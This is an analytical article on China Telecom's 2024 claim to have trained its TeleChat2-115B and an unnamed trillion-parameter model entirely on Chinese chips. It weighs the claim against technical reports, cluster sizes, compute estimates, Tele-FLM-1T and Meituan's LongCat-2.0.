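# China Telecom's 2024 claim to have trained its TeleChat models entirely on Chinese-made chips

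## What did China Telecom claim in 2024?

On 28 September 2024, the artificial intelligence institute of China Telecom, a state-owned Chinese phone and internet carrier, announced that it had trained two large language models entirely on chips made in China. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One, TeleChat2-115B, has 115 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the institute put it online for anyone to download. The other, which had no public name, has one trillion parameters.

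The institute, known as TeleAI, made the announcement on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app. Readers outside China learned of it mostly through Jiang's *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters trained with Chinese chips*, a short article in the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post. Jiang quoted TeleAI as saying that the result "indicates that China has truly realised total self-sufficiency in domestic LLM training", and reported that the work had taken "tens of thousands" of domestic chips. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later put the number at 8,000 for the TeleChat2 series in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*.

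"Total self-sufficiency" is a translator's English. Solidot, a Chinese technology news site, used the phrase 完全自给自足 ("complete self-sufficiency") in its item *中国电信使用国产芯片训练有 1 万亿参数的大模型*, but it links to the South China Morning Post for the story, so the phrase may well have been translated back from English. TeleAI's own Chinese wording appears in the model's documentation, *星辰语义大模型 TeleChat2* (Xingchen, "stars", is the brand name in Chinese). TeleAI writes that it trained the models 完全基于国产算力, "entirely on domestic computing power", and with a domestic software framework. It concludes that its computing power and framework are now 更自主可控, "more independent and controllable", which is a much weaker claim than total self-sufficiency. The word 国产, "domestically produced", describes a finished product and does not settle where its parts came from.

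China Telecom trains language models mostly to sell them. According to *Chinese telcos join rush build AI models despite chip shortage*, an analysis from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, the three big carriers (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) were each spending more than 10 billion yuan on AI servers and on offering models as a service. Their cloud businesses already served mainly government bodies and state-owned enterprises, for which a domestic supply chain is a selling point. Such a supply chain was not yet the norm. One China Mobile computing centre that MERICS describes had nearly 4,000 AI accelerator cards, and only 33 percent of its AI chips were domestic.

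### Training a model, and why it meant Nvidia

A language model learns from text that software has cut into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pre-training, the first and costliest stage, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability it gives to a whole text of T tokens is the product of these single predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

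Training slightly adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to real text, and repeats this for each batch over trillions of tokens. In shorter stages afterward, developers teach the model to hold a conversation and give answers people prefer.

Each nudge takes far too many multiplications for one processor, so developers spread the model and the text over hundreds or thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. This requires fast links between the chips and efficient software to divide the work, as well as fast chips.

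TeleAI trained its first models on equipment from Nvidia, an American chipmaker that sold the chips together with the technology to connect them. *TeleChat Technical Report* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of 80 machines, each with eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs), for a total of 640. Nvidia's own links connected the GPUs inside each machine, InfiniBand cables connected the machines to one another, and two other Nvidia technologies sped up the traffic. The system reached at most 57.6 percent of the chips' theoretical speed. A team that stops using Nvidia has to find a replacement for each of these parts.

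Chinese companies knew the difference between running a model on domestic chips and training one on them. Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips* relays a Reuters report from the same weeks about ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance already used Huawei's Ascend 910B processors to run finished models, which is less demanding than training them. It was still only planning to train a new model mainly on those chips, and reportedly expected it to be less powerful than its existing model, Doubao.

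### What the export controls barred

By September 2024 Chinese firms could no longer legally buy Nvidia's best chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence, which it would normally refuse, for selling China any chip that met both of two thresholds. The first was 4,800 for the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was 600 gigabytes per second for communication with other chips. The A100 narrowly met both, since it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Its successor, the H100, exceeded the thresholds by a wide margin.

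Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that had slower links but the same or nearly the same computing power. In October 2023 the department dropped the communication threshold and added a test of computing power relative to the chip's area, which brought both products under the ban. That left the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within the new limits and which has far less computing power. Silicon UK reports that ByteDance was the H20's biggest buyer. The United States also restricted the machinery for making advanced chips, and Dutch and Japanese suppliers came under restrictions too.

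These rules governed sales, so a company that already owned A100s could keep using them. There was also a black market, but Williams notes in *One of the world's largest mobile networks will train its trillion-parameter strong LLM* that firms such as ByteDance and Alibaba preferred the permitted chips, partly to avoid legal trouble and partly to keep Nvidia's technical support. A state-owned carrier that wanted to train a much larger model than before could choose weakened Nvidia chips, black-market chips, or chips from Huawei and its smaller Chinese rivals.

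### From TeleChat to TeleChat2

TeleAI released the first TeleChat models in January 2024, with 3, 7 and 12 billion parameters, and a larger 52-billion-parameter model on 16 May. The larger model's card, *星辰大模型(52B)* ("Xingchen large model (52B)"), makes no claim about domestic chips and recommends four A100s for running the model. TeleChat2 came in sizes of 7, 35 and 115 billion parameters, and TeleAI's phrase about domestic computing power applies to all three.

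| Models | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Training chips, according to TeleAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat (January 2024) | 3, 7 and 12 billion | 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 trillion | 640 Nvidia A100s |
| TeleChat-52B (May 2024) | 52 billion | 2 trillion | Not stated in the model card |
| TeleChat2 (from September 2024) | 7, 35 and 115 billion | 10 trillion for the largest | "Domestic computing power"; Huawei Ascend named in 2025 |

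The last row shows a larger jump in training work than in parameters, because the work of training models of this type grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens. By that measure, TeleChat2-115B needed about 48 times as much work as the three original models combined. He and colleagues give the training time for TeleChat as one month, including downtime. If that month covered all three models, the same 640 GPUs would have needed about four years to train the new one, so TeleAI needed a much larger cluster.

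The claim of September 2024 therefore applies only to two second-generation models, and TeleAI never claimed otherwise. *TeleChat* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), presented at a workshop on Chinese language processing on 16 August, six weeks before the announcement, describes the 7- and 12-billion-parameter models and lists the same 80 machines with the same Nvidia GPUs. China Telecom as a whole also still had a mix of foreign and Chinese suppliers. Zhang's slides from July 2024, *China Telecom's practice of AI in the network*, show Nvidia among the suppliers of the company's computing resources, alongside the Chinese names Huawei Ascend, Sugon, Kunlunxin and "Cambrian", evidently the chip start-up Cambricon.

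### What reporters could and could not establish

The slides also show why "domestic" did not necessarily mean Huawei. TeleAI named no supplier in its statement, as Jiang noted in the article's subheading, which added that China Telecom had a partnership with Huawei. The newspaper had some further grounds for suspecting Huawei, since Williams quotes it as saying that China Telecom had earlier disclosed it was developing language models with Huawei's Ascend chips. Williams also mentions that the carrier was looking at Cambricon's hardware.

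The Register, a British technology site, looked for firmer evidence and found what it called a hint of how TeleAI "may have trained the model". The project's page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, mentioned compatibility with the Atlas 800T A2, a Huawei training server. The Register's article of 2 October is excerpted in Slashdot's *China Trained a 1-Trillion-Parameter LLM Using Only Domestic Chips*, a post on an American news forum.

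The guess was reasonable, but the evidence was weak, because compatibility only shows where a model can run. In the documentation for Huawei's MindSpore framework, TeleAI gives speeds it measured on the Atlas 800T A2, but it also links to a version of TeleChat2 for GPUs and supplies scripts that convert the weights (the trained parameters) between the two formats. By the same reasoning, someone who saw only the GPU version could have concluded that the model was trained on GPUs. The specifications The Register repeated were also irrelevant, because they described the server's general-purpose processors, Arm-based Kunpeng 920s with 48 or 64 cores. The heavy arithmetic of training is done by Huawei's Ascend NPUs, the AI processors in the same machine.

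As the guess that Huawei supplied the chips spread, some coverage presented it as fact. Digi.no's *Kina trener stor KI-modell med lokal teknologi, til tross for sanksjoner*, a Norwegian trade-press report, states that TeleAI trained the model on Huawei's Atlas servers and repeats the Kunpeng details as if they described the training hardware. Williams wrote that Huawei had "likely" supplied most or all of the chips, but the article's headline named Huawei as the supplier without qualification and described the training as still to come.

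Some coverage also made the two models easy to confuse. The Register's article was about the 115-billion-parameter model, and its headline gave the size as 100 billion. Slashdot credited that article but put one trillion in its headline. A reader complained in the thread, and others correctly pointed out that the post linked to several articles and mentioned both models. Solidot's headline also said one trillion. The GitHub page and the Atlas server belonged to the smaller model, and TeleAI had disclosed almost nothing about the larger one, but anyone who skimmed the coverage would have thought that TeleAI had published a trillion-parameter model and that its code pointed to Huawei.

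There seem to have been very few independent reports. Jiang's article at one point misprints the model's name as "TeleChat2t-115B", and the same stray "t" appears in Silicon UK, Slashdot and Solidot. Much of the coverage repeated that article, with The Register's look at GitHub added in places. Tom's Hardware, another technology site, was among the more careful, and opened its assessment with "If the information is accurate". No reporter in this group had seen the cluster or spoken to someone who had.

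### Four claims in one

Together, TeleAI's announcement and the press coverage of it contain four claims. Each needs different evidence, and some could be true even if others are false.

- TeleAI trained the 115-billion-parameter model on Huawei chips. The model itself is easy to inspect: TeleAI's *TeleChat2-115B* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers the weights in 50 files under a permissive licence. But weights are only numbers, and they look much the same whichever processor produced them. The evidence has to come from TeleAI's account of the engineering and from whether that account adds up.

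- It trained a trillion-parameter model on domestic chips too. Without a name, outsiders could not tell which model to examine. The size alone also says little about the achievement, as some Slashdot readers objected. A developer can build a model of any size and train it on very little text, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, takes far less work than a dense model that uses all of them.

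- The chips were Chinese-made. Huawei is a Chinese company and designs the Ascend line, but a design is not a factory. A chip may be Chinese by brand and still depend on foreign manufacturing, memory or machinery.

- China was therefore self-sufficient in training language models. This is the boldest of the four and the only one that concerns a whole country. Even if TeleAI did everything it said, one state carrier's access to chips would not show that other Chinese developers could get them. ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 Ascend chips in 2024, according to the Reuters report that Silicon UK cites. By July it had received fewer than 30,000, and it could not set a timetable for its new model.

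## How was the 115-billion-parameter model trained, and does the account hold up?

TeleAI named the hardware in July 2025, ten months after the announcement. In the technical report on the series, Wang and colleagues write that they used a Huawei Atlas 900 A2 cluster with about 8,000 Ascend NPUs at China Telecom's cloud computing centre in Shanghai. Huawei's technology replaced much of the Nvidia technology used for the first TeleChat. Each machine holds eight NPUs connected by Huawei's HCCS links, and a 200-gigabit-per-second Ethernet network connects the machines. Huawei's MindSpore framework divides the work.

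Wang and colleagues never name the version of the NPU, but other documents indicate that it was almost certainly the Ascend 910B. Huawei's *Ascend Product Overview* puts the Atlas 900 A2 in the same training series as the Atlas 800T A2, the server that The Register had spotted on GitHub. For A2 hardware, the *Ascend A2 Docker Image Build and Usage Guide* for VeOmni, a model-training toolkit, lists a Huawei software package with "910b" in its name. Huawei made several variants of the 910B, and *ETH* (2026), a paper on training with mixed hardware, covers experiments on three that differ in speed. TeleAI's account doesn't show which variant it had.

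### Eight thousand chips or tens of thousands?

The 8,000 figure is lower than the "tens of thousands" of chips that Jiang reported in 2024, more likely because the earlier figure was mistranslated than because the claim was scaled back. Chinese companies call a large AI cluster 万卡, "ten-thousand-card". Chinese nouns do not normally mark the plural, so an English writer could easily turn the label into "tens of thousands of cards". The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China's first domestic liquid-cooled 10,000-card computing power cluster started construction* (2024) translates it as "10,000-card".

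China Telecom also uses the label 万卡 ("ten thousand cards") loosely. In December 2026 its chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said a 万卡 cluster of newer Ascend 910C chips had trained a later model, Xing-4.1, according to IT之家's *中国电信柯瑞文：坚持“国芯训国模”，将适度超前算力建设* (2026). Five days earlier, 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) had put the number of chips for that model at 8,192.

China Telecom opened a cluster of this kind in Shanghai's Lingang district on 22 March 2024. Its cloud arm, Tianyi Cloud, called it the country's first domestic, liquid-cooled, ten-thousand-card cluster in commercial operation (天翼云, 2024). It was part of a planned 15,000-card centre, and eight partner organisations signed up as the first users. Wang and colleagues do not mention Lingang, but the city, operator and approximate size match. By July, Tianyi Cloud had a second such cluster running in Beijing (天翼云, 2024), so "tens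 of thousands" could conceivably refer to both together. The largest arrangement that Wang and colleagues describe for the 115-billion-parameter model has 6,144 chips.

### How to split a model over 6,144 chips

The model was too large to fit on a single chip. Its weights alone take up 230 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes of memory, according to *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training with Ascend chips. Training also requires storing corrections to each parameter and running averages of past corrections, which typically brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.8 terabytes. TeleAI split each copy of the model across 64 chips and ran 96 copies in parallel.

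Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layer. Text passes through 96 layers in order, and TeleAI divided them among eight groups of chips, with about 12 layers per group and fewer for groups that ran short of memory. Each group runs its own layers and passes the result to the next group.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across the eight chips in a group. Each chip holds an eighth of the group's large weight matrices, multiplies its own portion and combines its partial result with the others'. This happens at every layer, so it makes sense to keep a group inside one machine, where the links are fastest. Eight groups make 64 chips, which is also the minimum that TeleAI specifies on its MindSpore code page for fine-tuning the whole model (training it further on a smaller set of examples).

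Data parallelism, which means training several copies of the model at once, supplies the remaining factor of 96. For each training step, TeleAI took 768 texts of about 8,000 tokens, some 6.3 million tokens in total, and gave eight texts to each of the 96 copies. Each copy used its texts to calculate a change to the parameters. The copies then averaged these changes over the network and applied the result, so they stayed identical. At that rate, ten trillion tokens take about 1.6 million steps.

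A pipeline loses time whenever it fills up or empties. At the start of a step, the eighth group has nothing to do until a text has passed through the other seven. Developers therefore feed in the texts in small portions called micro-batches, so that the groups can work on different portions at once. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei's report on a similar model of its own, gives the idle share of the time for p pipeline stages and n micro-batches:

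idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

With eight stages and eight micro-batches, the chips would be idle for 7/15 of the time, or 47 percent. More micro-batches would reduce this but would also put more text into each step, and a model can learn less well if the steps are too large. Wang and colleagues give 4 to 8 million tokens per step as the usual range early in training. If the text per step is limited in this way, adding copies of the model leaves fewer texts for each copy.

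TeleAI reduced the idle time with virtual pipeline stages, which give each group three separate blocks of four layers instead of 12 consecutive layers. The first group might have layers 1–4, 33–36 and 65–68. A text then reaches the eighth group after 28 layers instead of 84, which shortens the wait. In the formula this multiplies n by three, so the idle share falls to 7/31, or 23 percent. It also increases traffic between the groups, because every text now passes through them three times. Huawei's figures for Pangu Ultra fit the same formula, with six blocks per group cutting the idle share from 30.45 to 6.8 percent.

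### How much of the chips' speed TeleAI used

Idle time lowers a run's model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful operations. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Waiting for data and repeating calculations also lower MFU. To save memory, TeleAI's software discarded some intermediate results and calculated them again later, and only the first calculation counts towards MFU.

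Wang and colleagues report an MFU of 33.8 to 36.3 percent. The idle shares below are calculated from the formula, assuming each micro-batch holds one text.

| Chips | Copies × pipeline × tensor | Virtual stages | Micro-batches per copy | Idle share (calculated) | MFU (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 × 8 × 8 | 1 | 16 | 30% | 36.3% |
| 4,096 | 64 × 8 × 8 | 2 | 8 | 30% | 33.8% |
| 6,144 | 96 × 8 × 8 | 3 | 8 | 23% | 34.1% |

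The pattern is believable. From 512 to 4,096 chips, the idle share stays the same but MFU drops by 2.5 points, as expected when eight times as many chips have to exchange results. At 6,144 chips, the idle share falls by almost eight points but MFU barely rises, probably because the additional traffic offset most of the gain from less idle time.

The figures are also not suspiciously good compared with those from other large training runs. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports 113 to 126 trillion operations per second for each Nvidia A100, or 36 to 40 percent of the chip's maximum of 312 trillion. Huawei's engineers reached 52 percent on 8,192 Ascend NPUs when they trained Pangu Ultra, up from about 43 percent before their last round of improvements.

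### What broke

Hardware failures caused most of the interruptions. Wang and colleagues list 184 hardware failures during pre-training. Optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for the cables, caused 36, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside the processor, caused 33. They attribute only eight to the NPUs or their AI cores, although they class 57 as "others". The mean time between failures was four days, and the longest unbroken training run lasted 12 days.

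These numbers do not fit together well. If 184 failures had come four days apart, pre-training would have taken two years, but over four months they would have come about every 16 hours. Perhaps the four-day average covers only the core hardware, or only the later part of training, when TeleAI had tightened its inspections. Some failures may not have stopped the run. Wang and colleagues do not define the average precisely enough to tell.

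The developers openly describe problems that remained. They had no efficient tools for diagnosing faults, so they struggled to interpret error codes and to find the machine where a chain of errors had started. They also could not properly monitor the space and speed of their shared storage. These admissions are unflattering and sound like they come from people who have run a large job on this equipment, but they do not show which job it was.

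### Was there enough time?

An outsider can at least calculate whether the cluster was big enough. Training a dense model such as TeleChat2-115B takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections:

6 × 115 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

TeleAI's code page gives a speed of 158 tokens per second per chip for fine-tuning the model. At that speed, 6,144 chips would process about 971,000 tokens per second and would need 119 days for ten trillion tokens. Fine-tuning speed only approximates pre-training speed, but the reported MFU allows a second estimate. MindVL lists peak speeds of 376 and 400 trillion operations per second for two Ascend versions. Based on the MFU and the lower peak speed, each chip would process roughly 185 tokens per second.

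| Basis of the estimate | 6,144 chips | 4,096 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning speed on the code page | 119 days | 179 days |
| Reported MFU and a peak of 376 trillion operations per second | 101 days | 153 days |

The model was announced 190 days after the Lingang cluster opened. With 6,144 chips, TeleAI would have had at least ten weeks left for breakdowns, for testing and for training the model to hold a conversation. With 4,096 chips and the slower speed, it would have had 11 days left, and it is hard to believe that was enough. Wang and colleagues do not say how long either arrangement ran, but they report a batch size of 6 million tokens for the 115-billion-parameter model, which matches the 6,144-chip arrangement.

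The cluster was also used for other work. Wang and colleagues appear to have trained the 35-billion-parameter version on ten trillion tokens too. At the speeds on the code page, the two models together would have used about 63 percent of the capacity of 8,000 chips over 190 days. That leaves some capacity, but not a great deal, for outside customers and for the trillion-parameter model, if TeleAI trained it there.

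Every input to these estimates comes from China Telecom or Huawei, including the chip's peak speed, which is Huawei's own specification. The calculation could have shown that TeleAI's hardware was too slow to do what TeleAI claimed, but it showed no such problem. A false account with consistent figures would also pass this test.

### How good was the model?

In TeleAI's own tests, TeleChat2 was competent but not clearly better than a smaller rival, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Wang and colleagues first compared the base models, which had not yet been trained for conversation. TeleChat2 scored 81.0 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and Qwen scored 77.2. On the harder MMLU-Pro, TeleChat2 scored 53.2 and Qwen 63.8. TeleChat2 trailed on 11 of the 19 tests, including all four in programming. Among the finished chat models, TeleChat2 scored 72.0 on the mathematics test MATH500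 and Qwen scored 82.0, though TeleChat2 did slightly better on AlignBench, a test in Chinese.

Even TeleChat2's lead on MMLU is doubtful. Huawei's Pangu Ultra team reported 85.0 for the same Qwen base model, also with five worked examples in the prompt, which would put TeleChat2 four points behind. But on MMLU-Pro, TeleAI gave Qwen 63.8 and Huawei gave it 58.3, so TeleAI did not score its rival lower on every test. The two teams evidently ran the tests differently, so small leads in either table mean little.

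### What outsiders can check

Neither the weights that TeleAI published nor its MindSpore code can prove which chips it trained the model on, but two details in the code are suggestive. The default configuration for the 115-billion-parameter model is for 4,096 chips, and users with fewer have to change it. Hardly anyone would fine-tune a model on that many, so the setting looks like a leftover from pre-training, and it matches an arrangement in the 2025 report. The code also includes a file for "fine-grained multi-replica" processing, a method of calculating and communicating at the same time, which Wang and colleagues say they used.

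Huawei's involvement adds some support to the account. Wang and colleagues thank two Huawei teams for engineering help on the Ascend cluster. Huawei also reports training its own model, Pangu Ultra, on Ascend chips. With 135 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion tokens, Pangu Ultra took about 55 percent more computation than TeleChat2-115B. TeleAI is therefore not the only source to report a run of this size on Ascend chips, but Huawei sells the chips and is not a neutral source.

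No one outside the two companies is known to have audited or replicated the training. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, covers the successor TeleChat2.5. It lists no base weights or training data and only sparse code, and its sole source for the hardware is the developers' technical report. A listing in the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, would not be independent proof either. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, papers often leave out the amount of computation, and the group then has to estimate it.

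TeleAI could settle much of this by opening its records. With copies of the model saved at different points in training, and the training text that followed each one, an auditor could rerun part of the training on Ascend chips and compare the prediction errors with the logged ones. That would confirm the training history but might not identify the chips. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests before launch, a later model's errors diverged across hardware platforms at first but agreed after the team fixed a software inconsistency. To identify the chips, an auditor would need the scheduling system's logs, which should tie the job to particular machines and dates, along with repair records for the failed parts and access to the machines in Shanghai.

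## What is known about the trillion-parameter model?

Very little is known about the trillion-parameter model. As Jiang reported, TeleAI announced only its size and the use of domestic chips. It did not publish a name, architecture, amount of training text, test results or weights. By December 2026, nothing that anyone could link to the model seems to have appeared.

TeleAI's documents on the TeleChat2 series leave out the trillion-parameter model. In the Chinese documentation, TeleAI lists models with 7, 35 and 115 billion parameters. In the 2025 report, Wang and colleagues give layer counts and training settings only for the two larger ones. They write that the Shanghai centre has enough computing power to train trillion-parameter models and that MindSpore can divide such models among chips. If they had already trained one there, they would have had good reason to mention it at this point.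 Companies do keep models private, so the omission does not prove that TeleAI never trained the model, but it is odd given how proudly TeleAI had announced it.

TeleAI later documented a trillion-parameter model. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues described TeleChat3-MoE, a new series whose largest model has 1,119 billion parameters, and reported that they had trained it from start to finish on 8,192 Ascend devices. This makes the 2024 claim somewhat easier to believe, since the cluster was about the same size. But the paper came 15 months after the claim, which is a long time in this field, and Liu and colleagues present TeleChat3-MoE as their latest series, not as the 2024 model.

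China Telecom's main model, Xing4.1-Preview, is now much smaller, with 285 billion parameters, of which it uses 17 billion for each token. 杨 (2026), in *中国电信发布星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview 芯片、框架、训练全流程国产化*, reports that the company again describes the model's chips, framework and training as all domestic. According to 量子位, the developers set a ceiling of 300 billion parameters because software agents call a model many times in a row, so delays add up.

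### How much training could it have had?

The unnamed model's size matters less than whether it was dense or a mixture of experts. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In the largest TeleChat3 model, each layer uses eight of 384 experts for each token, plus one that processes every token. Judging by the layer sizes that Liu and colleagues publish, the model uses roughly 36 billion of its 1,119 billion parameters per token. A dense model of one trillion parameters uses all of them for every token, so it needs about 28 times as much computation per token.

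On the estimate given earlier, the two larger TeleChat2 models would have used 63 percent of the Shanghai cluster's capacity between its opening and the announcement, leaving about 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations. With that, China Telecom could have trained a dense trillion-parameter model on at most 0.9 trillion tokens, which is less than one token per parameter, compared with 87 for TeleChat2-115B. It could have trained a mixture-of-experts model like the one in TeleChat3 on more than 20 trillion tokens if the chips worked equally efficiently, which is optimistic for this type of model. China Telecom also had its second cluster in Beijing from July, so neither figure is a strict limit.

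There is one hint that the model was dense. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* describes the TeleChat3 series as the first large mixture-of-experts models trained entirely on domestically designed chips. If that is right, the 2024 model cannot have been a mixture-of-experts model. But claims of a "first" in this kind of coverage are not reliable evidence. For example, 量子位 credits Xing4.1-Preview with taking domestic training to the scale of a hundred billion parameters, which TeleAI says it had reached two years earlier with TeleChat2-115B.

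### Tele-FLM-1T

Tele-FLM-1T is the only known model from the right period that fits the description. *52B to 1T* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) described it in July 2024, less than three months before the announcement. It was a joint project of TeleAI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It is a dense model with 1,084 billion parameters, which would almost certainly be rounded to one trillion in publicity. Four of the later TeleChat2 report's six lead authors worked on it.

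The team lacked the computing power to train a model of that size from scratch, so it enlarged a smaller one in stages. It first trained a 52-billion-parameter model on 2,003 billion tokens. It then enlarged the model to 102 billion parameters and trained it on another 300 billion tokens, and finally enlarged it to 1,084 billion parameters and trained it on 15.7 billion more tokens.

Growing a model carries a risk. New parameters that have learned nothing will scramble the output, and the model then has to relearn what it already knew. Li and colleagues avoided this with masks, numbers that multiply the contribution of every new part. A layer in a model of this type adds a correction f to whatever it receives, so a new layer with mask m works, in simplified form, like this:

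output = input + m × f(input)

At the moment of growth, m is 0, so the new layer passes its input through unchanged and the enlarged model gives exactly the same answers as the small one. Over the following training steps, m rises linearly to 1, giving the rest of the model time to adjust as the new layer gains influence. The rise took 2,000 steps in the first enlargement and 200 in the second. Li and colleagues found that the prediction error fluctuates temporarily if the transition is too short and declines more slowly if it is too long.

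Li and colleagues made the model deeper by increasing the number of layers from 64 to 80 and then to 140. Each new layer started as a copy of a neighbouring one, and the choice of which to copy made a considerable difference. Layers near the middle of the model changed their input least, so they preferred to copy those. They also avoided copying any layer more than twice. They made the model wider by increasing the number of values that represent each token from 8,192 to 10,240 and then to 20,480. The parameters for the extra width started as small random numbers, which did no harm while the mask was 0.

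The final model passed a trillion parameters because its feed-forward blocks are unusually wide. Each layer contains one of these blocks, which expands the values for a token and then compresses them again. Li and colleagues made the block 98,304 values wide instead of the usual 54,592 for a model with these dimensions. At the usual width, the model would have had about 708 billion parameters, so about a third of the trillion depends on this choice. The researchers say the extra width was meant to improve the model's efficiency and how it represents knowledge, and they did search for good widths at each stage.

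Li and colleagues report that after each enlargement, the model recovered what it had learned in the previous stage and its prediction error fell faster. That is evidence that the method works at this scale. They could not compare the result with a trillion-parameter model trained from scratch, and they had too little computing power left to run a comprehensive set of benchmarks. The final stage lasted fewer than 8,000 steps, against about 1.6 million for TeleChat2-115B. Outsiders can examine the model's weights, which are on Hugging Face in 75 files in CofeAI's *Tele-FLM-1T* repository, though the README file there is only 31 bytes long.

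### Which chips trained Tele-FLM-1T?

The 52-billion-parameter stage used Nvidia chips. The April 2024 paper on that model, *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (Li, Yao and colleagues), lists 112 servers with eight A800 GPUs each, or 896 GPUs, connected by InfiniBand. Training took around two months, including downtime.

TeleChat-52B, which TeleAI released in May 2024, is probably the same model as Tele-FLM-52B or a close relative, since the two have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same two trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues also cite two 2024 papers by "Li et al." as part of the TeleChat series, and these appear to be the Tele-FLM papers.

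Li and colleagues do not name the hardware used for the stages at 102 billion and 1,084 billion parameters. At the pace of the first stage, the same 896 GPUs could have finished the second in about 17 days and the third in about ten, so the team would not have needed a new cluster. The team may also have used domestic chips, since China Telecom's Shanghai cluster had opened in March. Even then, about 69 percent of the total training work would have run on Nvidia hardware.

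Tele-FLM-1T therefore cannot have been trained entirely on Chinese-made chips. Either the unnamed model in TeleAI's September 2024 claim is a different one, or TeleAI left out a qualification, for example that the claim covered only the last stages of training, or some further training after July.

The public record does not settle whether the unnamed trillion-parameter model is Tele-FLM-1T or a different model. The size, date and people involved all fit Tele-FLM-1T. But that model already had a name, and its developers had publicly promised to release the weights, so it is hard to see why TeleAI would present it without a name two months later. TeleAI could clear this up by publishing the model's layer count, number of training tokens and starting weights.

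### Why a trillion parameters can mean so little

Tele-FLM-1T shows how a parameter count can mislead, whether or not it is the model in China Telecom's claim. The table again uses six operations per parameter per token to estimate training compute. For the mixture-of-experts model, it includes only the parameters used for each token.

| Model | Parameters | In use per token | Training tokens | Training work (FLOP, calculated) |
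|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-FLM, first stage | 53 billion | All | 2,003 billion | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| Tele-FLM, second stage | 102 billion | All | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Tele-FLM, third stage | 1,084 billion | All | 15.7 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| TeleChat2-115B | 115 billion | All | 10,000 billion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 1,600 billion | About 48 billion | Over 35,000 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

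The three Tele-FLM stages together took 9.2 × 10²³ operations, less than a seventh as many as TeleChat2-115B, although the finished Tele-FLM model is more than nine times as large. The third stage, the only one with a trillion parameters, took the fewest operations. At the speed TeleAI reports for fine-tuning TeleChat2-115B, 6,144 Ascend chips could have completed that stage in under two days.

A large model poses engineering problems that a small one does not. A trillion-parameter model typically needs about 16 terabytes of memory during training, and dividing it among hundreds of chips without errors is difficult. A team that does this on domestic hardware learns something useful, but it can do so in a few days of training, without producing a good model. If TeleAI's unnamed model had a similarly short run at full size, TeleChat2-115B was by far the greater achievement, although the trillion-parameter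 model got most of the headlines.

### LongCat-2.0 and the claim to be first

In the summer of 2026 Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, published a trillion-parameter model along with much of the information that TeleAI had withheld. The model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion total parameters, about 48 billion of them used per token, and more than 35 trillion tokens of training text. By these figures, training the model took about ten times as much computation as all the Tele-FLM stages combined, and roughly one and a half times as much as TeleChat2-115B.

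The total parameter count is also a generous measure of this model's size, because it includes 135 billion parameters in a table of stored values for short sequences of tokens. The model mostly looks these values up instead of calculating with them. The table alone has more parameters than all of TeleChat2-115B.

Unlike TeleAI's model, LongCat-2.0 can be inspected, because Meituan released its weights under the permissive MIT licence. Meituan also published test scores comparing it with the leading American models of the time. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Meituan tested its own model but took the rivals' scores from their developers' reports, so a one-point gap means little. LongCat-2.0 was still clearly competitive, but nobody can say whether TeleAI's 2024 model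 was.

Meituan has been more guarded about the hardware. Reuters reported in *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* that the cluster had 50,000 Chinese-made processors and that the company did not name the chipmaker. The English model card does not call the chips Chinese and describes them as "AI ASIC superpods", which are large groups of tightly linked AI chips. According to Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026), Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX quickly confirmed that their hardware supports the model. As with TeleChat2 and the Atlas server, this shows which hardware can run the model, but not which hardware Meituan used to train it.

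Meituan writes that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days". If it took two million, or 40 days on 50,000 chips, each chip would have done roughly 58 trillion useful operations per second. That is around half the rate implied by TeleAI's fine-tuning speed for the Ascend 910B, which is believable because a mixture-of-experts model has to send far more data between chips. As with TeleChat2, this rough check relies on the developer's own numbers.

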